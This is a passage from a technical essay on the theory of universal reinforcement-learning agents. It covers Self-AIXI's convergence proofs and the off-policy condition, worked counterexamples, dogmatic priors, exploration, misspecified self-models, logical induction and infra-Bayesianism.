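Catt and colleagues write the left-hand relation as an equality, which is too strong. In the earlier two-lever room, an agent that expects to pull the good lever with probability 0.6 values entering at 0.6, but it earns 1 once inside. The proof still holds because it uses only the inequality.

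### Membership closes the one-step gap

The one-step gap is what the agent would gain, by its own forecast, if it took the best action now and then behaved as ζ predicts. Policy improvement bounds it by V^S − V^ζ. The merging distance D in turn bounds that difference in value, so

0 ≤ max_a Q^ζ(h, a) − V^ζ(h) ≤ V^S(h) − V^ζ(h) ≤ D(π_S, ζ | h).

The proof uses the assumption that π_S is in P only at this step. Under that assumption, the forecast merges with the agent's real behaviour, so D goes to zero on the histories that π_S produces, and the one-step gap goes to zero with it.

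The agent then sees almost no benefit in changing a single action. It may still miss a better plan that requires two changes, such as playing L and then choosing well.

### The condition on actions the agent does not take

Lemma 15 of the paper deals with longer plans. Let Δ(h) = V^opt(h) − V(h) be the shortfall of some policy with value V. The shortfall now is at most the one-step gap plus γ times the expected shortfall at the next step, after whichever action makes that later shortfall largest. The agent may never take that action, in which case merging gives no information about what would follow it. The lemma therefore assumes that, from some time on,

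The expected value of the largest ξ-weighted average of Δ(h a e) over actions a is at most 1 + α times the expected value of Δ(h a e), or E[ max_a Σ_e ξ(e | h, a) · Δ(h a e) ] ≤ (1 + α) · E[ Δ(h a e) ], with 1 + α < 1/γ.

On the right-hand side, the action a is the agent's own. Catt and colleagues call a policy that meets this condition "sensible off-policy". The average shortfall after the worst action may be only slightly larger than the average shortfall after the agent's own action. The excess must be below about 11 percent with a discount factor of 0.9 and below about 1 percent with 0.99, so the condition becomes stricter as the agent becomes more patient.

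Suppose the expected one-step gap stays below β, and let δ be the largest expected shortfall from then on. The condition gives δ ≤ β + γ(1 + α)δ, and therefore

δ ≤ β / (1 − γ(1 + α)).

For γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and a one-step gap of 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.018. The shortfall goes to zero as the gap does.

Catt and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that π_S meets the condition, "bar some exotic counter-example classes" of environments. In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues called the condition technical and slightly unnatural, and wrote that nobody had shown it for any combination of policy class and environment class. It does hold trivially when the rewards don't depend on the agent's actions, because every policy is then optimal and both sides of the inequality are zero.

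It is also unclear which policy's shortfall the condition measures. In Lemma 15, a single policy produces the histories and has the shortfall Δ. In the proof of Theorem 16, π_S produces the histories, but Δ is V^opt − V^ζ, the shortfall of the forecast. The lemma's argument still works if the off-policy condition also uses V^ζ, but calling π_S sensible off-policy would normally mean a condition on V^S, which isn't enough.

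### An agent that always plays R

A repeated version of the earlier one-round problem shows the difference. Each round has two steps. At the first step, the agent plays L or R, and at the second, g or b. All reward arrives at the second step:

- After R, the reward is 0.6 whichever action follows.
- After L, the reward is 1 for g and 0 for b.

The agent knows these rules. Its class contains a coin-flipper and the agent's own policy, each with weight 1/2. One possibility for the agent's own policy is to play R at the start of every round and g at every second step, whatever has happened before. With the evidential formula, this is indeed what Self-AIXI does:

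- *At the start of a round, if the agent has followed the policy so far.* Playing L would rule out the agent's own policy and leave only the coin-flipper. The agent then expects 0.5 from this round and 0.55 from each later one. If it plays R, it expects 0.6 now and between 0.55 and 0.6 in each later round, so it plays R.
- *At the start of a round, after any departure from the policy.* Only the coin-flipper remains, so later rounds look the same either way. R is worth 0.6 and L is worth 0.5, so the agent plays R.
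- *At the second step.* After L, g earns 1 and b earns 0. After R, the action doesn't affect the reward, but b could rule out the agent's own policy and would never improve the forecast, so g is at least as good.

The agent's policy is therefore in its class, with half the prior weight. Each round multiplies its odds against the coin-flipper by four. After five rounds it has weight 0.999, and the agent assigns probability 0.9995 to playing R. Its forecast of what would follow L never improves, because it never plays L. The agent earns 0.6 in every round, although playing L and then g would earn 1.

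For a discount factor of 0.9, V^opt is 0.47 and V^S is 0.28 at the start of every round. Both are below the reward per round because reward arrives only at every second step. The difference of 0.19 never shrinks, so the conclusion of Theorem 16 is false here. The table uses the values at the start of a round after many rounds to show which assumption fails.

| | Using the forecast's value V^ζ | Using the agent's own value V^S |
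|---|---|---|
| One-step gap | Goes to zero | Stays at 0.036 |
| Shortfall after R | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| Shortfall after L | 0.242 | 0.171 |
| Off-policy condition | Fails | Holds |

With V^ζ, the shortfall after L is 1.42 times the shortfall after R, but the condition allows a ratio of at most 1.11. The condition also fails for every other discount factor. The example is therefore consistent with Theorem 16 if the condition refers to V^ζ, as the proof requires. If the condition refers to V^S, the example meets every assumption of the theorem and contradicts its conclusion. Using V^S throughout the proof wouldn't help, because the one-step gap would no longer vanish.

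Several variations give the same result or a worse one.

The loss can be much larger. Suppose R gives a reward of only 0.02, and the coin-flipper is replaced with a policy that plays g after L only one time in a hundred. The agent then expects only 0.01 from L, so it still plays R forever and earns 0.02 per round instead of 1.

The causal formula does not remove the problem. In the original class, it would make the agent switch to L, because the forecast still includes the agent's own policy, which plays g after L. But suppose the class also contains a third policy that plays R and would play b after L. If this policy and the agent's own each have weight 0.4 and the coin-flipper has 0.2, L is worth 0.5, and the agent plays R. The two policies that play R act the same on every history that occurs, so their weights stay equal and the estimated value of L never rises above 0.5.

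*The condition can fail even when the agent behaves optimally.* The earlier agent knows that button R always pays 1 and button L always pays 0, and its class contains "always R" and a coin-flipper. It presses R from the start, which is optimal. An L would rule out "always R" and leave only the coin-flipper, so the forecast's shortfall after an L is 0.5. Its shortfall after R goes to zero, so no constant factor can relate the two.

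The last case points to a general difficulty. If the forecast becomes optimal on the agent's own histories, the right-hand side of the condition goes to zero, so the left-hand side must too. That requires the forecast to become nearly optimal after every single departure as well, although the agent may have no evidence about its behaviour there. This makes the conjecture doubtful for the version of the condition that the proof needs. The environments in these examples are very simple, and the trouble comes from the policy class.

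If an agent's policy class contains its own policy, its behaviour is guaranteed to become consistent with its beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that several embedded agents whose hypothesis classes contain the truth converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that no agent takes.

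### From believed value to true value

Theorem 16 averages over histories from the mixture ξ, but the agent faces one environment μ. Theorem 18 extends the result to any μ in M. Since ξ dominates μ with constant w(μ), the expected gap under μ is at most 1/w(μ) times the gap under ξ. If μ has prior weight 1/50, the gap can be up to fifty times as large, but it still goes to zero. Theorem 18 also needs the off-policy condition, though its statement doesn't repeat it, because its proof relies on Theorem 16.

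Both theorems still measure value by the agent's beliefs, ξ. Catt and colleagues restate Theorem 18 in terms of Legg–Hutter intelligence, a policy's value averaged over the environments in M with their current weights. By this measure, Self-AIXI's intelligence approaches the maximum.

Theorem 21 concerns true value. It states that, in μ, the expected difference between the value of AIXI's policy and the value of Self-AIXI's goes to zero. The proof splits this difference into three parts:

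1. the difference between the true and the believed value of AIXI's policy;
2. the difference between the believed values of the two policies, which Theorem 18 covers;
3. the difference between the believed and the true value of Self-AIXI's policy, which vanishes by merging.

The first part needs a new assumption that, on the histories Self-AIXI produces, ξ comes to predict correctly what would happen if AIXI's policy took over. Merging doesn't guarantee this, because AIXI might take actions that Self-AIXI never tries. Theorem 21 therefore depends on assumptions about untried actions for both the environment model and the self-model.

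### When an optimal learner exists

Where Theorem 21 applies, it shows only that Self-AIXI does as well as AIXI. A stronger property, being self-optimizing, requires the agent's value to approach the optimal value in whichever environment in M is the true one. For some classes M, no agent can be self-optimizing. For example, if one of two doors leads to permanent reward and the other to permanent zero reward, and M includes both arrangements, no agent can be sure of choosing the right door.

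Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments Based on Bayes-Mixtures*, showed that if M admits any self-optimizing policies, the Bayes-optimal policy for the mixture ξ is one of them. Hutter's example of such a class is the ergodic Markov decision processes, in which, roughly, the next situation depends only on the present one and the action, and no mistake is permanent.

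Theorem 22 of the Self-AIXI paper gives a similar result with an additional assumption. Suppose there are policies π₁, π₂, … in P whose values approach the optimum in every environment of M. Self-AIXI's value then approaches the optimum in μ if, for every time t and history h of that length,

V^ζ(h) ≥ V^{π_t}(h) − ε_t, with ε_t → 0.

The proof bounds Self-AIXI's shortfall from the optimal value, averaged over environments with the agent's current weights. By policy improvement, this average is no larger than the forecast's average shortfall. By the extra assumption, the forecast's average shortfall exceeds that of π_t, which goes to zero, by at most ε_t. The true environment's weight doesn't go to zero on the histories it produces, so Self-AIXI's shortfall in that environment must go to zero.

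This proof assumes directly that the forecast is already almost as good as a successful learner after every history, and it never uses the assumption that π_S is in P. The repeated game with L and R violates the condition on the forecast, because the forecast earns about 0.6 per round where another policy earns 1. The condition holds trivially if ζ is itself a self-optimizing policy, since every π_t can then be ζ. Catt and colleagues say they haven't yet shown that interesting classes M and P satisfy all the assumptions together.

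They also caution that, with geometric discounting, there may be no widely recognised classes of environments that admit self-optimizing policies. Self-AIXI uses geometric discounting, so the guarantee may have few applications even if the extra assumption holds.

### AIXI can also get stuck

AIXI would not get stuck in the repeated game, because it takes a maximum over its later actions. It expects to play g after L, so it plays L. But it can make a similar mistake about its environment. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns the true value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take.

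They use this to construct a "dogmatic prior". Choose any computable policy π and any small number ε. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives reward 0 forever after the first departure. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so their relative weights never change. With ε = 0.01, ν keeps about 99 percent of the weight. AIXI values departing from π at less than 0.01, because it is almost certain that departing leads to zero reward forever. AIXI therefore follows π as long as π is worth more than 0.01, even if π does almost nothing useful. Leike and Hutter show that for every computable policy, some prior of this kind makes AIXI perform almost exactly as that policy does in any environment.

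In both failures, a belief keeps the agent from ever making the departure that would test it. Under a dogmatic prior, AIXI stays with π because it believes the world would punish a departure. The Self-AIXI agent in the repeated game stays with R because it believes it would play badly after L. Self-AIXI also uses an environment mixture, so it can have both problems. If its ξ is dogmatic, AIXI with the same ξ is a poor standard, so a proof that Self-AIXI converges to it doesn't show that Self-AIXI performs well.

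Maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence is also relative to the prior used in the measure. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with one universal prior can score close to the minimum when another universal prior sets the weights.

### What exploration adds

Leike and Hutter suggest extra exploration to reduce AIXI's dependence on its prior. *A Model-Free Universal AI* uses the same idea to prove a guarantee for Self-AIXI without the off-policy condition. Its agent is the earlier variant of Self-AIXI that takes a random action with a small probability, τ, at each step. If P contains this exploring policy and M contains the true environment, then with probability 1 the agent's value eventually stays within some ε of the optimal value, where ε depends on τ. Like Theorem 22, this result compares the agent with the true optimum, but it doesn't require the forecast to be nearly as good as a successful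 learner already. Theorems 16, 18 and 21 instead concern the expected gap between Self-AIXI and AIXI.

In the repeated game, exploration removes the bad solution. Suppose τ = 0.1 and the agent's own policy preferred R in every round. It would play L with probability 0.05, and g after L with probability 0.95. After five rounds of R and g, the agent's own policy would be about 613 times as likely as the coin-flipper. Considering L would reduce this ratio to only about 61, so the agent would forecast g after L with probability 0.94. L would then look much better than R, and the agent would switch. A policy that always prefers R therefore can't be the agent's own policy. Such a policy could persist despite exploration in the one-round problem because the agent had no earlier rounds from which to learn about itself.

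The general proof uses the same fact. With two actions and exploration rate τ, any particular sequence of k actions has probability at least (τ/2)^k, so the agent can't remain badly wrong about what follows it without also being wrong about histories that really occur. The forecast error after such a sequence is at most a constant times (2/τ)^k times the distance D, and D goes to zero. Discounting makes it safe to ignore sequences beyond some fixed length. In the limit, the remaining loss is at most 2τ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.005, this bound is 0.1.

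The guarantee gives no useful estimate of how long this takes. With these numbers, the proof has to consider sequences of about 38 actions to keep the ignored future's contribution to at most 0.02. The factor (2/τ)^k is then about 10⁹⁹, so the bound applies only once D falls below about 10⁻⁹⁹. Real agents might learn much sooner, since the bound covers the worst case.

The same paper proves that AIQI also comes within ε of optimal, under the earlier assumption about its class of return predictors. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the theorem allows an exploration rate of 0.001 and predictions of the reward over the next 66 steps, rounded to thousandths. The guarantee covers only histories that AIQI produces itself. If another policy generated the history, AIQI may learn the values of that policy's actions, and the paper proves that AIQI can then fail even where a self-optimizing policy exists.

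Wyeth and colleagues use a different form of exploration, Thompson sampling, for players who don't know their game. Each player draws an environment at random, using its current weights, follows the optimal policy for that environment for some time, and then draws again. With suitable priors, the resulting policy belongs to the class that a shared reflective oracle defines. If every player uses it, the probability that each player's policy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. Because a Thompson sampler plans optimally for the environment it has drawn, it doesn't need to predict its own future actions.

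Exploration is dangerous when some mistakes are permanent. If one of two buttons ends all future reward, an agent with τ = 0.01 presses it by accident with probability 0.005 per step, and the probability that it does so within a thousand steps is above 99 percent. The agent still counts as asymptotically optimal, because it is compared with the best that any policy could achieve from its present history, and after it presses that button every policy achieves zero. Catt and colleagues cite a proof that agents meeting the stronger standards of asymptotic optimality die with certainty, and they chose convergence to AIXI in expectation instead. That choice requires the off-policy condition, because an agent that never experiments needs some other reason to be right about the actions it avoids.

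## What survives when the agent lies outside its class

The guarantees in the last section assume that P contains π_S, but ordinary classes often don't. Without it, the forecast ζ still predicts nearly as well as the best policy in P, and by its own estimates the agent does at least as well as it would by following ζ. But the forecast may never become accurate about the distant future, and the proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI no longer works.

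### A limit on forecasting error

Suppose that each time the agent acts, we penalize its forecast by −ln p, where p is the probability that the forecast gave to the action taken. This penalty is called the log-loss and is measured in nats. It is 0.69 nats when p is 1/2 and 0.01 nats when p is 0.99.

Let π′ be any policy in P. Since ζ is a sum that includes ω(π′) times π′, every sequence of actions satisfies

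ζ(a₁…aₙ) ≥ ω(π′) · π′(a₁…aₙ).

Divide π_S(a₁…aₙ) by both sides, take logarithms, and average over the histories that π_S really produces:

E ln [ π_S / ζ ] ≤ ln(1/ω(π′)) + E ln [ π_S / π′ ].

The left-hand side is the total expected log-loss of ζ minus that of a forecaster that predicts with π_S. The first term on the right is a one-time loss due to the prior. The second is the divergence of π_S from π′, which usually grows with every step. If P contains π_S, one can choose π′ = π_S, and only the first term remains.

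Suppose the agent is deterministic and P contains a policy A that has prior weight 1/1000 and always gives the agent's actual action probability 0.99. A's limit on total log-loss starts at ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, and rises by 0.01005 nats with each step. Suppose P also contains a policy B that has a prior weight of one in a billion and gives the actual action probability 0.999. The table shows the limits from A and B, and the limit if P contained π_S itself with weight 1/1000.

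| Steps | Limit from A | Limit from B | Limit if P contained π_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.9 | 20.8 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 17.0 | 21.7 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 107.4 | 30.7 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 1,011.9 | 120.8 | 6.9 |

With A alone, the total log loss over the first 10,000 steps is at most about 107 nats, or 0.011 per step. Each forecast that gives the actual action a probability of 1/2 or less adds at least 0.69 nats to the loss, so at most 154 such forecasts can occur in those steps. If P contained π_S, at most nine could ever occur.

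All these limits hold at once, so the lowest one applies, which is B's after about 1,500 steps. If P contains policies whose per-step divergence from π_S is arbitrarily small, the average error of ζ goes to zero, because the penalty from any one policy's prior is spread over more and more steps. The total error may still grow forever.

The limit can be useless if π′ gives probability zero to even one action the agent takes. If π′ is "always R" and the agent presses L once, the divergence is infinite, and Bayes' rule eliminates π′ even if it predicts every other press correctly. A candidate that gives R probability 0.99 is not eliminated. If the agent presses L at every hundredth step, that candidate's average log-loss is 0.056 nats per step.

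The limit also depends on how close P comes to the agent. In the earlier environment that rewards the agent for contradicting a computable ζ, ζ gives each actual press a probability of at most 1/2 and so loses at least 0.69 nats per step. By the inequality above, every policy in P must also lose at least about 0.69 nats per step in the long run, which is no better than predicting each press with a coin flip.

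*Embedded Agency* (2019), which covers problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes hypotheses as experts and posterior weights as the trust placed in them. Bayes' rule then keeps the loss bounded relative to the best expert, even if every expert is wrong. But the paper notes that existing optimality results for AIXI's actions need realizability.

### Good forecasts of the next step, poor forecasts of the future

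Small errors at each step add up. If the forecast assigns probability 0.99 to the agent's actual press at every step, it assigns the next 100 presses together a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, although the agent is certain to make them. The whole infinite sequence gets probability zero, so the merging distance D stays at 1, its largest possible value.

How much this matters depends on the discount factor. Suppose an agent stands at a gate where it can choose a steady reward of 0.6 per step or enter a corridor. In the corridor, every press of R gives reward 1, and the first press of L ends all reward. The agent knows these rules. Its class contains one policy, which presses R with probability 0.99 inside the corridor. Once inside, the agent would press R every time, so the corridor is really worth 1. By its forecast, however, the corridor is worth

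(1 − γ) · 0.99 / (1 − 0.99γ).

| Discount factor | Forecast value of the corridor | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91 | Enters and earns 1 per step |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | Takes 0.6 per step |
| 0.999 | 0.09 | Takes 0.6 per step |

The same one percent error that does no harm to an impatient agent determines a patient agent's choice. The agent that enters never corrects the error, because its class contains no better candidate.

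Similar questions arise when a learner predicts someone else's policy. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves guarantees for an imitator that weighs candidate policies for a demonstrator by Bayes' rule and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of the leading candidates gives it. The proof requires the class to contain the demonstrator. The paper lists this requirement among the main weaknesses of its results and calls it infeasible in many contexts. It tentatively suggests that if the closest policy in the class rarely causes some bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it too. In the corridor, the candidate policy almost never ruins the agent on any one step but almost always does over a few hundred steps, so "rarely" has to refer to the whole period of interest.

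### What happens to value

Policy improvement holds for any class P, so V^S ≥ V^ζ even when the agent's policy is outside P. In the corridor problem, the agent with discount factor 0.9 expects 0.91 and gets 1.

The one-step gap, which is what the agent would gain by its own forecast from one better action, also stays under control. Let a* be the action the agent takes after history h. With the evidential formula, and since all values lie between 0 and 1,

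max_a Q^ζ(h, a) − V^ζ(h) = Σ_a ζ(a | h) · [ Q^ζ(h, a*) − Q^ζ(h, a) ] ≤ 1 − ζ(a* | h).

Since 1 − p is never larger than −ln p, the gap at each step is at most the log-loss at that step. With policy A in the class, the gap averages at most 0.011 over 10,000 steps. If the class contained the agent's own policy, the average gap would go to zero.

Inferring a small total shortfall from a small one-step gap requires the off-policy condition, which the last section's examples made doubtful. Suppose the condition holds and the expected gap stays below 0.011 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and α = 0.05, Lemma 15 limits the shortfall from AIXI's value to 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.99 and α = 0.005, the limit is 2.2, which is uninformative because no shortfall can exceed 1.

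The result for exploring agents doesn't help here either, because it multiplies D by a factor that was about 10⁹⁹ in the earlier example. The product is informative only if D becomes tiny.

Catt and colleagues are more optimistic. They write that Self-AIXI will generally still perform well if P contains a policy close in divergence to the optimal one, and that known bounds for Bayesian mixtures can make this precise, but they leave the analysis to future work. The bound derived above instead concerns the distance between a candidate and the agent's own policy, and it limits only forecasting error.

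Taken literally, the claim about the optimal policy is false. In the earlier repeated game, R earns 0.6 per round, L followed by g earns 1, and L followed by b earns 0. Let P contain the optimal policy "L, then g" with weight 0.01 and a coin-flipper with weight 0.99. Because P contains the optimal policy, the divergence between that policy and the closest candidate is zero. If the agent plays L at the first step, the optimal policy's weight rises to 0.02, and the agent expects 0.51 in this round and 0.56 in each later round. If it plays R, it eliminates the optimal policy and expects 0.6 now and 0.55 in each later round. With a discount factor of 0.9, it plays R. Only the coin-flipper is then left, so the agent plays R in every later round and earns 0.6 forever. With a prior weight above about 0.02 on the optimal policy, it would have started with L.

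### Wrong beliefs about actions can spoil beliefs about the world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about the environment separate from its predictions of its own actions. The weights in ξ depend only on how well each environment predicted the percepts, given the actions. If M contains the true environment, ξ learns to predict the percepts for any sequence of actions, however badly ζ predicts the actions.

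An agent with a single mixture over universes has no such protection. Suppose its class holds two universes with equal weight. The buttons work a light:

| Universe | Agent's presses | Light |
|---|---|---|
| U₁ | R or L with equal probability | On after R, off after L |
| U₂ | Always R | On with probability 0.9 |

The agent always presses R and the light copies the press. U₁ describes the light perfectly but gives each press only probability 1/2. U₂ predicts the press perfectly and the light with probability 0.9. Each round therefore multiplies the odds in favour of U₂ by 1.8, and after ten rounds they are about 357 to 1. The agent ends up forecasting the light with probability 0.9 forever, because the class contains the right environment only in combination with the wrong policy.

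A much larger class does not remove the problem entirely. Wyeth and Hutter consider Solomonoff's mixture over whole histories in an environment whose percept is a copy of the action. They adapt a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that, for some sequences of actions, the probability the mixture assigns to the correct percept never converges to 1. Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as if an adversary chose them, because the agent's policy lies outside the class, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about its actions. Nobody knows whether the agent itself would ever produce one of these sequences.

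Rescaling the forecasts so that they sum to 1 partly fixes this. The rescaled mixture learns to predict every deterministic environment in the usual universal class, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the interaction never stops. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments with random percepts, but the question is open.

### Which hypothesis a misspecified learner settles on

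A hypothesis class is misspecified when none of its hypotheses is true. In 1966, Robert Berk showed that Bayesian beliefs then concentrate on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth, provided the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution and some regularity conditions hold.

Suppose an agent presses R with probability 0.7 at every step, and its class contains policies that press R with probability 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Their divergences from the agent's actual policy are 0.082, 0.022 and 0.154 per step, so the weight of the 0.6 policy approaches 1. The agent becomes certain of a false description of itself because the weights only compare candidates with one another. It would need a separate test to detect that even the best candidate fits badly.

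If two hypotheses are equally close, the weights may never settle. Suppose the agent flips a fair coin to choose between L and R, and the two hypotheses give R probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. Each R multiplies the odds in favour of the second hypothesis by 3, and each L divides them by 3, so the odds are 3 to the power of the number of Rs minus the number of Ls. After 1,000 presses, this difference is typically around 30 in one direction or the other, so the agent is practically certain of one hypothesis. But the difference returns to zero infinitely often, so although the agent is nearly certain most of the time, the hypothesis it favours keeps switching.

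Equal weights on the two candidates would give the correct forecast of 1/2, but Bayes' rule doesn't keep the weights equal. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) studies learners who depart from Bayes' rule. Its proof concerns beliefs that settle on the weights whose averaged forecast gives the data the highest expected log-probability, which in this example are the equal weights.

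Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found a more troubling failure in simulations published in 2017. They used ordinary linear regression, which assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere, on data where it was not. The class contained a simple model that was good, though not exactly true. As the sample grew, the weights moved to more and more complicated models that predicted worse. This happened because an average of several bad models can fit the data better than any single model, as in the coin example, so the update favors models whose average fits well. Their remedy is to slow learning down by raising each likelihood to a power below 1, which their method chooses from the data.

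This doesn't contradict the limit on log-loss, which concerns the averaged forecast, but it matters for agents that rely on individual candidates. The causal version of Self-AIXI does so because it depends on what each candidate would do after an action the candidate may never take. A Thompson sampler does so because it draws a single hypothesis and acts on it.

An agent's data also depend on its beliefs, because its beliefs guide its actions. Which candidate is closest to the truth therefore depends on which candidates the agent believes. In 2016, Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo built this circular dependence into a solution concept called Berk–Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given its beliefs, and those beliefs give weight only to the models that are closest to the truth when the players use those strategies. Nash equilibrium is the special case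 in which the models are right and the players can learn everything that matters.

A self-predicting agent can show the same circle. Suppose its class holds two policies, each with weight 1/2, one that presses R with probability 0.9 and one that presses R with probability 0.1. The environment rewards whichever button is less likely under the forecast, or L if they are equally likely. The agent has discount factor 0.4, so it always takes the immediate reward.

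1. The forecast of R is 1/2, and the agent presses L.
2. The odds become 9 to 1 for the second policy, and the forecast of R falls to 0.18. The agent presses R.
3. The odds return to 1 to 1, and the cycle starts again.

The agent presses each button half the time, so the two candidates are equally close and their weights stay balanced on average. It loses 1.2 nats per step. Adding a coin-flipping forecaster to the class would lower the loss to about 0.69, and no computable forecast can do better against this environment.

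### Context trees as an approximate self-model

In the earlier experiments by Catt and colleagues, the agent used self-prediction during search even though its policy class did not contain its own policy. Self-prediction raised scores in the three harder environments and made little difference in the two easier ones.

The self-predicting agent and the baseline both maximised undiscounted reward over a fixed number of future steps, which varied by environment. Both took random actions with probability 0.2 × 0.999ᵗ at step t, which adds up to about 200 random actions in 10,000 steps, most of them early. The reported scores are average rewards over the last 2,000 steps. Catt and colleagues chose a shorter run than the study that introduced the baseline, to see the early phase of learning. They note that the baseline also reaches optimal performance in the three harder environments with more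 data and computation, so the advantage they found is in speed.

The self-model is a context tree over the agent's recent history, as deep as the tree that models the environment. Each candidate gives fixed probabilities for the next bit of the history based on the recent bits. But the real agent's response to the same recent events changes as its environment model learns, so there is no reason to expect any candidate to match it.

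The limit on log-loss still applies, but in a modified form, because the candidates have continuously adjustable probabilities and so no single one has positive prior weight. Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens, who published the method in 1995, bounded its loss relative to the best tree. A tree with S contexts adds at most 2S − 1 bits for its shape and ½ log₂(n/S) + 1 bits for each context's probability, where n is the number of binary predictions. With 16 contexts and 10,000 predictions, the bound is about 121 bits, or 0.012 bits per prediction. The self-model is then nearly as good as the best 16-context description of the agent. How good that description is depends on the agent, and Catt and colleagues do not report the self-model's accuracy.

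Search also makes these agents less sensitive to errors in the self-model. The self-model only suggests moves inside the simulations, so a poor suggestion wastes some of the 500 simulations run for each move but doesn't decide the action. In the theory's one-step agent, the forecast of later moves directly determines the value of the current move, so an agent that doesn't search could still make the mistake in the corridor example.

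The context-tree version of AIQI departs from its theory in a similar way. The optimality proof in *A Model-Free Universal AI* requires the interval between recorded returns to be longer than the horizon over which the agent predicts reward. The experiments set the two equal because the paper treats the extra length as only a device for the proof. The context trees also might not contain the true distribution of returns.

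### Logical induction

A Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to everything that can happen. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces hypotheses with traders, which may bet on some questions and ignore the rest. The goal was to assign probabilities to statements of logic and mathematics before anyone has proved or refuted them. Ordinary probability theory cannot do this, because it requires certainty about every logical consequence of what one knows. The statements can be about programs, including the program that assigns the probabilities.

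Every day, their reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for sentences in a formal language. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true and 0 otherwise, so a price of 0.7 represents a 70 percent probability. Meanwhile, a slow process lists theorems one by one. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader in a certain class can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The class contains every trader whose strategy a polynomial-time program can generate. The inductor need not be in this class, and it takes much longer to run than any of the traders. The limit on traders' profits replaces the assumption that the truth is in the class.

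Garrabrant and colleagues show that a program can compute such prices. Each day it combines the traders into a single one, with a budget for each, and looks for prices at which this combined trader can't profit. It uses an adjustment that raises the price of every sentence the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of every sentence the trader would sell, keeping prices between 0 and 1. Trades must change continuously with prices, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices the trader buys only at 1 and sells only at 0, and neither kind of trade can profit. For example, if the trader buys a sentence below 0.8 and sells it above 0.8, its price is 0.8.

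Exact fixed points can be incomputable, but an approximate one is enough here. On day n, the program searches through rational prices until it finds some at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ. The gains over all days then add up to at most 1.

#### What it guarantees about self-prediction

Garrabrant and colleagues prove several theorems about the inductor's beliefs about its own prices. The first, introspection, applies to any sequence of sentences that a program can write down efficiently, one for each day. If the inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n lies between two numbers a and b by some margin, its price for the claim "my price for this sentence is between a and b" approaches 1. If the price lies outside the interval by that margin, the price of the claim approaches 0. The margin shrinks to zero over time. Without it, the theorem would require the inductor to recognise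 prices exactly on the boundary.

A second theorem concerns sentences designed to contradict the inductor. Let the nth sentence be true exactly if its own price on day n is below 0.8. If the price were well below 0.8, the sentence would be true and traders would buy, and if it were above 0.8, the sentence would be false and traders would sell. The theorem shows that the price converges to 0.8, so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether it lies just above or just below, and the sentences look true about 80 percent of the time. The reflective oracle answers a self-contradicting machine with a random reply, whereas the inductor's price is an ordinary number, and the sentence has a definite truth value that anyone can check afterwards by calculating the price precisely enough.

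This agrees with the diagonal argument. Suppose an agent presses R exactly when the inductor gives "the agent presses R today" a price below 1/2. This is the inductor's contrary policy, so the inductor can never learn it. The price approaches 1/2, and the forecast keeps losing about 0.69 nats on every press. Still, no efficient strategy can profit from these errors.

The remaining theorems are about future beliefs. On average, the inductor doesn't expect to change its mind: its price for a sentence today is close to the price it expects on a later day. It also trusts its later self, in the sense that

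E_now( φ | P_later(φ) > p ) is at least about p.

If the inductor learned today that it would one day give φ a probability above 0.95, it would give φ at least about 0.95 now. The precise theorem replaces the sharp condition "above p" with one that changes gradually near p. With the sharp condition, the theorem would fail for sentences that contradict their own later probability, because the inductor can correctly expect that probability to be wrong.

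The results are useful for an agent's own actions when the agent behaves regularly. If the agent's program always outputs R, and the formal theory can prove this for each day, the inductor learns to give R a price near 1 in good time, even if running the program would take much longer than the inductor has. If the presses show no pattern that efficient traders can find, the price approaches the frequency of R, just as the inductor assigns a probability of about 10 percent to a distant digit of π being 7.

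#### What it leaves open

Garrabrant and colleagues note that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and that its guarantees hold only in the limit, with poor bounds on convergence time. They add that it is not a decision-making algorithm. The theorems cover what the inductor believes and don't provide anything like policy improvement or convergence to AIXI.

Untried actions are a problem here too. To compare buttons, an agent needs to know what would follow if it pressed L. It could use the inductor's probabilities conditional on "the agent presses L today". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditional prices form a logical inductor if the condition is consistent with the theory. But if the theory proves that the agent will press R, the condition contradicts the theory, so this guarantee no longer applies and the conditional prices may be anything. Self-AIXI has the same problem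 after an action to which its policy gives probability zero, but here the agent may have proved what it will do.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Another way to drop the true-hypothesis assumption is to allow incomplete hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in a series of online posts in 2020, does this by making each hypothesis a set of probability distributions. The agent judges a policy by its worst expected result over the set.

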